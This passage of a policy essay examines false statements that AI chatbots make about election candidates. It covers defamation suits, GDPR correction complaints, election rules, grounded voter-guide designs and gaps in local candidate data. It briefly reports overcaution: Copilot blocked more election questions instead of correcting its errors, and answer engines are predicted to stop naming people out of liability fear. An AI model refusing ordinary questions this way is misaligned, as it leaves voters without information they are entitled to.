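Volokh had counted nine American lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output by June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The Starbuck litigation is the most advanced of the cases discussed here that concern a politically active person.

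Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot said he had taken part in the January 6, 2021, riot at the US Capitol. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that they settled four months later. That October he sued Google over 22 statements, including claims that he had sexually assaulted women and shot a man in the leg. Google replied that he had misused its tools to produce the statements and that his complaint "fails to name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*).

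On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the suit, so the two sides can now gather evidence. The decision is a poor guide to who will win, because Delaware's rules required Adams to accept the allegations as true and decide only whether the suit could succeed.

Starbuck's best argument for actual malice is his allegation that Google's legal department received two letters from him about the problem before any of the 22 statements appeared. A weaker argument, discussed in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), is that Google's AI allegedly produced text confessing to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. But a model cannot reliably report why its developers built it as they did, so the confession may be another confabulation. So may the model's statement that it had given false information about him to exactly 2,843,917 users.

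Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has clearer evidence of harm. Customers canceled contracts, saying they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. The government had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that the company is suing Google for more than $100 million and that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. A candidate would have trouble producing similar evidence, because voters don't usually tell her when a false description changed their vote.

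Namesake errors have also led to lawsuits. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) includes the case of Jeffery Battle, who sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had merged him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The dispute went to private arbitration, so it may never produce a public ruling that candidates could cite.

Even a strong case would come too late to help a candidate before the election. Starbuck waited nine months after suing Google for a decision that the suit could continue, and a school board campaign may last three months.

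### Wrong personal data in Europe

European data protection law suits candidates better than defamation law in one respect, because it covers errors that aren't defamatory. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected, normally within a month. A person doesn't have to prove lost income or show what the company knew to get a correction.

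The Austrian privacy group noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in April 2024, over a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else about him too.

The second complaint, in March 2025, was about a Norwegian with no public profile, Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. It also correctly gave his hometown and the number and sex of his children, which could have made the story convincing to anyone who knew him slightly. ChatGPT stopped making the accusation when it began searching the web for information about people, but noyb argued that the false data could still be in the model.

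British politicians can use similar rules. Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, has asked a court to make xAI delete sexualized images of her and prevent its Grok chatbot from generating more, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). She is relying on a section of the Data Protection Act that lets courts order compliance. If she succeeds, a candidate might seek a similar order against a false biography, although a court may consider an error about someone's employer less urgent than a sexual image.

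### Rules made for elections

British law forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in both local and national elections, but only if the person making them intends to affect the result. A chatbot that confuses two people with the same name has no such intent, and its developer probably doesn't either.

Demos wants AI companies to be liable for such errors. After finding invented scandals in its Scottish test, it urged the government to close the regulatory gap. Its polling found that 47 percent of British adults worried about chatbots giving inaccurate information about elections and candidates, Local Government Lawyer reported. The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections in the United Kingdom, has also asked for legal controls.

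Brazil restricts what chatbots can do during elections, including recommending candidates. But according to a brief AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*, the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all gave false or misleading information or recommended candidates before the 2026 elections. The summary gives no error rates, but it suggests that a ban has little effect unless somebody tests the products and enforces the ban.

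A ban on recommendations also does little for a candidate whom an assistant describes falsely, because the assistant can obey the ban and still invent a fraud conviction when asked a neutral question about her career.

### Getting a correction

A candidate who finds a false answer about herself can report it through the product's feedback button, send the company a legal or privacy request, or try to change the pages the assistant reads. She should first save a copy of the answer, with the date and the question, because the assistant may answer differently next time.

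Even formal complaints have a poor record of stopping false statements. Keene says Google privately apologized in 2025 and blamed an unknown error, but his amended complaint lists new false statements from as recently as September 28, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Sergii Grybniak, who brought the two lawsuits Volokh counted in June, alleges that Google and X continued to overstate a court ruling against him after he told them about the error. These are allegations, but the Munich court's record documents a similar failure. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search on February 10, 2026, returned much the same answer as before, after the companies in that case had sent Google a formal warning.

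Researchers have also had little success getting errors fixed. AlgorithmWatch told the developers about errors it had found before two German state elections, then checked whether answers improved before a third. Only Microsoft's answers changed, and the main improvement was that Copilot blocked more questions.

A written complaint to the company is still worth sending in the United States, because it can help prove that the company knew a statement was false. It should quote the statement and include evidence against it. Starbuck did not attach his letters to his lawsuit, and Google argued that he therefore had not shown what it knew.

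If the error comes from a web page, correcting that page can be faster. The operator of myvotega.com corrected his site after the Washington Post contacted him. Candidates can also publish a page with their full name, town and career, as Dustin Lloyd did in Missouri, which may help an assistant tell them apart from namesakes. But if the assistant invented the claim, there is no page to correct, and a page denying a fraud conviction may be the first to put the candidate's name and the word "fraud" together.

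OpenAI's privacy policy has let people request a correction when ChatGPT gets facts about them wrong. OpenAI warns that it may not be able to make the correction, in which case they can ask it to remove their information from ChatGPT's answers. Removal may suit a private person, but if a candidate's information is removed, a voter who asks who is running might not see her name.

A better process would remove the false claim without removing the candidate from the assistant's answers. The company could confirm her identity from the election office's list and respond within two days while voting is under way. If the assistant had no source for an accusation, the company should suppress it immediately, without asking her to prove that she never committed the crime. If there was a source, she should have to show that it was wrong or about someone else. Otherwise, a candidate for county treasurer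 could use the process to hide a real embezzlement conviction.

Many assistants save past conversations, so the company could also add a correction to the conversations in which users received the false answer. A newspaper can't ensure that the people who read an error will also see its correction.

### Whether liability would silence assistants

Warning users about mistakes doesn't protect the person they are asking about, and high average accuracy is little comfort to a candidate who is falsely said to have a criminal conviction. Yet these are the developers' main defenses. Google told Connor that it invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews and that the vast majority are accurate. After ChatGPT made false claims about a law professor, OpenAI pointed to the warning it gives people when they sign up.

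The stronger argument against liability is that companies might stop answering questions about people like her. Manic (2026) predicts in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that answer engines will become more cautious in response to the Munich ruling and stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. First-time candidates with common names would be in the same position. A company earns almost nothing from an accurate answer about a library board candidate, but a single lawsuit could cost it millions of dollars, so it might block the candidate's name, as happened with Brian Hood's.

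The Georgia court in *Walters* had a related concern that if developers were liable simply because they knew their models sometimes make mistakes, no amount of care would protect them. Making companies liable for every error would therefore be a mistake. A narrower rule could cover serious accusations that an assistant makes without a source, or keeps repeating after the candidate has reported them. Companies could comply by checking such claims and handling complaints promptly. They would have no good reason to stop naming candidates, because repeating a name and office from the county's official list carries almost no legal risk.

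## Are voters better served when assistants work from curated candidate data?

Curated data probably serves voters better than an open web search, as long as it covers the race. With a checked list of candidates, an assistant is less likely to invent a contest or leave somebody out. But the largest databases cover only some local races, and for many of those they list little more than the candidates' names.

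Researchers have tested assistants that use curated data on statewide ballot measures and national parties, and during the 2024 general election. None of them has published results for school board, county or city council races.

### How a grounded voter guide works

A grounded voter guide is an assistant that answers only from documents its makers have approved. University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* is an example, a chatbot that researchers built for the November 2026 election in Montgomery County, Maryland. It works in five steps:

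1. Software copies pages from the websites of the state and county boards of elections and keeps only material about the 2026 midterms.
2. It cuts the pages into passages of about 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a voter asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and picks the seven passages closest to it.
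4. A language model writes an answer from those passages and cites them.
5. A final check deletes any link to a site that isn't on the approved list. If the passages don't contain enough to answer the question, the software sends it to a person for review.

The third step measures closeness by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a and b are the two lists of numbers. The similarity equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have little in common. Like a web search, the software returns its closest matches even when none of them answers the question, so the guide depends heavily on the last step, where the software has to detect that seven related passages don't answer the question even when combined.

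A guide to candidates could avoid some of this trouble by storing its facts in a database, with one row per candidate, and looking them up by ID number. If the row has no entry for a candidate's view on a school bond, the lookup returns nothing. The ID number would also distinguish two candidates named Robert Garcia.

The check on links covers only the address, not the sentence the link is meant to support. A false claim followed by a link to a real county web page would pass.

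VIOLETS covers voting procedures such as registration, mail ballots and vote counting, not candidates. The researchers include "Who should I vote for?" among the questions they use to try to elicit improper answers. They designed a trial that randomly assigns county residents to use the chatbot, search official information themselves or answer unrelated questions, but they have not yet published results.

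### What the experiments measured

The most detailed results come from *BallotBot*, a California study by Ash, Galletta and Opocher. In October 2024, they gave half of their 1,463 voters the state's official voter guide as a web page and the other half a chatbot that answered only from that guide. Each voter took a five-question quiz about a statewide ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Voters could consult their source during the quiz and earned 20 cents for each right answer.

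When the answer was deep in the guide, people with the web page got 75.7 percent of questions right, while people with the chatbot got 89.4 percent. Chatbot users were also about seven seconds faster on these questions and about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. When the answer was on the first page or two, both groups got about 82 percent right.

The chatbot was useful because it found facts in a long document. The California guide has four or five pages on each measure, with analysis by state officials and arguments from both sides. A school board candidate's 200-word statement takes a minute to read, so a chatbot can't save a voter much time on it, though it might help with a pamphlet of sixty such statements.

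A chatbot can make a guide easier to use, but it can't add information that the guide lacks. A second task in the experiment is more relevant to this problem of thin records. Participants looked for answers to questions they had written down at the start. Chatbot users spent 80 percent longer on this, which Ash and colleagues interpret as greater engagement, but they were no more likely to report finding an answer. About a quarter of each group found none.

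A week later, the two groups scored about the same on a quiz they took without their sources. The lack of difference matters less than it would in a classroom, because a voter can fill in a mail ballot with the assistant open.

The experiment closest to candidate races used data from Ballotpedia. Stanford Impact Labs reports that 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas took part during the 2024 election. Some used an AI guide based on that data, and the others used whatever source of election information they preferred. That was a good comparison, because it is what people would do without the guide. Those who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility toward the other party, and they chose candidates closer to their policy preferences.

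They also rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since someone who knows nothing about a candidate can't tell whether a description is right. Stanford Impact Labs doesn't report the size of the effects or separate results for down-ballot races. The published paper, *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), also includes a national survey in which many adults were open to using AI for voter information but worried about accuracy and bias.

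Two studies of party politics differ on how much voting aids change people's preferences. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) tested a chatbot that drew on official party documents in three experiments aimed at young adults. Participants learned more about where the parties stood, but the effects on which party they preferred were weaker. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues studied a conventional tool, without a chatbot, that compares a voter's answers on a list of issues with the parties' positions. In experiments during Britain's 2024 general election, it had a lasting effect on people's knowledge of how close they were to each party, and it moved their preferences toward the parties it recommended. One possible reason for the difference is that a personal match is easier to remember and act on than a set of facts.

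General assistants can also do well without curated data when the subject is well documented. Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute ran randomized trials with 2,858 people and found that talking to an assistant improved political knowledge about as much as searching the web did. The trials covered political issues on which good pages were easy to find. For a library board candidate, the two methods might produce equal results only because neither turns up any information.

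Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change and had it recommend a party to each. Just under 70 percent of its recommendations matched those of a formula based on experts' ratings of the parties. For a slim majority of voters, the recommended party was closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and for just over 10 percent it was further away. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did and hardly ever recommended two of the smaller parties. The researchers could not trace the cause. Curated data on the parties' positions would make it easier to see whether the model had the facts wrong or had weighed them oddly, though it wouldn't necessarily remove such a bias.

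Nobody seems to have run the experiment needed to answer this question for local races, although a suitable design exists. *Civic Option*, by Boudreau, Elmendorf and MacKenzie, describes a survey experiment during a local election that randomly assigned people to receive party endorsements, a voter guide or nothing, or to choose among these. Researchers could add an assistant that works from curated candidate data as another option. Letting some people choose is important because, according to Stanford Impact Labs, the voters who know least about politics are also the least likely to use voter guides.

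### What Democracy Works supplies to ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic both get election data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects it from election offices and other sources. In 2026 the companies described this data as a way to help people learn how to vote, not decide whom to vote for.

Early in 2024, Democracy Works announced the first arrangement, which only linked users to TurboVote, its website for voters. American users who asked Claude for voting information would see a pop-up offering to take them there. Anthropic later reported that TurboVote had added the names of all candidates in federal and state elections.

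In May 2026, Democracy Works (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI. By October 20, OpenAI had put the nonprofit's information on registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements directly into ChatGPT. Anthropic announced that month that Claude would similarly show state-specific voting details and up-to-date results, according to 710 WOR's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026). For recent news about candidates, Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* points to web search instead.

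Democracy Works' *Elections API* describes a data feed for companies that includes contests, candidates and ballot measures alongside dates and rules. The search company Perplexity has said it chose Democracy Works partly for information on elected offices. But a company that buys the feed doesn't have to use all of it.

In States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), Luis Lozada, the nonprofit's chief executive, says AI models "aren't built to track a candidate filing from three days ago," while the feed takes its data from the jurisdiction responsible for it. That seems true of voting rules, but Democracy Works' *Enhance Voter Engagement with Reliable Ballot Information* names Ballotpedia as its source for the 2024 candidates, with daily updates. A filing from three days ago would therefore appear only if Ballotpedia had already found it.

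As Schaul and Duncan point out, the partnerships did not prevent significant errors in the Washington Post's test of voter guides. The most likely reason is that the partnerships supplied deadlines and polling places, which can't correct an assistant that lists a candidate for state treasurer as running for the US Senate. ChatGPT may also have written some of the guides without OpenAI's integration, because the Post published its results in late October, soon after OpenAI announced that the integration was live.

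Designing an assistant to use good sources doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Amazon told the Post that Alexa is designed to draw on established sources for elections, including the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, but Alexa+ still named the wrong congressional district more often than most of its rivals. Amazon said it had found the cause but did not say what it was. An assistant can have the right database and still look up the wrong address, or answer from memory when the lookup fails.

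Referring voters to a trusted site avoids these mistakes only if they visit it. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) cites research finding that people are highly unlikely to click on source links after reading an AI summary.

### How much of the local ballot the databases cover

Ballotpedia has the widest coverage of the sources described here, and it is open about its limits. It covers every federal and state legislative race. At the local level, its full coverage is limited to the 100 largest cities and the counties that overlap them, some offices in state capitals, and 475 school districts. Those districts include the country's largest but make up fewer than 4 percent of the total of about 13,000.

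Ballotpedia has also been adding other local races state by state. The expansion took in about 19,000 elections in 2022, about 12,600 the next year and about 37,000 the year after that. Ballotpedia aimed to add another 30,000 in 2025, which would bring the total to about 99,000. If each of the more than 500,000 local offices came up for election once in those four years, the expansion would reach about a fifth of them. The true share could well be higher, because one election can fill several seats and these figures exclude the races Ballotpedia covers in full. But for the added races, Ballotpedia promises only the date, the name of the office and a list of candidates, with other information "as available."

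Democracy Works leaves out elections in places with 5,000 people or fewer. About three quarters of American towns and cities are that small, according to the Census Bureau, although most Americans live in larger ones. The Center for Tech and Civic Life, another nonprofit, gathers candidates' names, parties, contact details and websites from election officials. It covers all counties in November general elections, but only most major cities.

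These limits make one recent promise hard to believe. When Ballotpedia gave its data to VoteMate, an AI election assistant, Ballotpedia's chief executive, Leslie Graves, said the two could answer questions about a school board race "just as fluently" as they explain a complex statewide measure (GlobeNewswire's *Ballotpedia Names VoteMate Official AI Partner* (2026)). VoteMate's answers about such a race may well be fluent, but in most districts it will have few facts to base them on.

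Ballotpedia and the League of Women Voters send candidates questionnaires so that voters can learn what the candidates think as well as who is running. Ballotpedia's questionnaire is called Candidate Connection, and the League publishes its answers in a guide called VOTE411.

| Questionnaire | Candidates counted | Share who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Connection, 2020 | Congress | 32.9% |
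| Candidate Connection, 2020 | All offices Ballotpedia covered | 16.4% |
| Candidate Connection, 2023 | Full coverage only, in a year of mostly local respondents | 12.7% |
| Candidate Connection, 2024 | Full coverage only, all levels | 19.2% |
| Candidate Connection, 2025 | Contested races, with mostly city and school board respondents | 5.0% |
| VOTE411, 2024 | National median | 51% |

The pattern suggests that candidates for lower offices answer less often, but only Ballotpedia's 2020 figures compare one level of office with the rest in the same year. Ballotpedia reported its highest rate so far, 19.2 percent, in 2024. Its 2023 and 2024 figures both exclude the local races added in the expansion.

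The 2025 figure is the most relevant to local races. Ballotpedia received answers from 1,879 candidates in contested races, which implies about 37,600 such candidates. About as many ran unopposed, and only 111 of them, or roughly 0.3 percent, answered.

The League's much higher rate shows that local effort can increase participation. In Connecticut, 54 percent of candidates in Lower Fairfield County took part in 2024, compared with 33 percent in the next-best region. The League of Women Voters' *VOTE411 Election 2024 Report* attributes the gap largely to the area's 12 local chapters. Candidates may find a neighbor harder to ignore than an email from a national website. But Connecticut holds most of its municipal elections in odd years, so these were mainly candidates for higher offices.

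Comparing candidates requires an answer from each of them. If three people are running and each has an independent 5 percent chance of replying, the chance that at least one replies is 14 percent, but the chance that all three do is only about 1 in 8,000. Even at the League's 51 percent response rate, all three would reply in only about 13 percent of races.

### What election offices could publish, and who would pay

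Election offices already hold the most important missing data, because every candidate on the printed ballot has filed papers with one of them. But about 10,000 jurisdictions publish election information in different ways, according to Democracy Works. BallotReady, a company that sells candidate data, says the data is spread across "filing cabinets and PDFs."

An election office could instead publish a machine-readable file with a row for each candidate. Each row would need the candidate's name as it appears on the ballot, an identification number, the office and district, the party if there is one, any website the candidate has supplied, and whether the candidate has withdrawn. It should also include the date it was last changed. The file would fix incomplete lists, prevent many mix-ups between people with the same name, and show which seats are up this year.

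Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* argues that when official sources are absent, AI systems "do not go silent—they hallucinate." This is too sweeping, since some current models decline to answer when they lack a source, though that still leaves the voter without a list of candidates.

Candidate lists could be shared the way voting locations already are. Through the Voting Information Project, Democracy Works collects voting locations from state and local officials, and Google offers them to any developer for free (Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026)).

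Typing in the data would be cheap. Suppose 125,000 local races a year have two candidates each, and a clerk needs ten minutes per candidate. At $40 an hour, the work would cost about $1.7 million a year nationwide. Getting thousands of offices to adopt one format and keep the data current would cost much more, and a small county may have only one or two people to run its elections.

Nonprofits and their customers now bear much of the cost of curated data. Democracy Works asks for donations and charges for its feed, and Ballotpedia's *Buy Political Data* offers candidate data for sale. Private funding can also make some voters trust a source less. The Daily Wire's *AI Giants Turn To George Soros Funded Nonprofit For Election Information* attacked the AI companies' partnerships because Democracy Works has received money from Soros's Open Society and from Pierre Omidyar, another liberal billionaire.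 A donor's politics don't make a polling place listing wrong, and voters can check the listing on the official site, but a summary of a candidate's views is harder to check.

States should pay for official candidate lists and publish them free, so that small developers get the same data as OpenAI. AI companies could help pay for questionnaires and for the volunteers who remind candidates to reply, but civic groups should choose the questions, because a company asking the county board to approve a data center has an interest in what candidates say about it.

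Election offices could also collect more information from the candidates themselves. Where candidates must pay for a printed statement, as some do in California, the county could post statements online for free, because doing so costs almost nothing. Some candidates still wouldn't write one, but a missing statement would no longer mean the candidate couldn't afford one.
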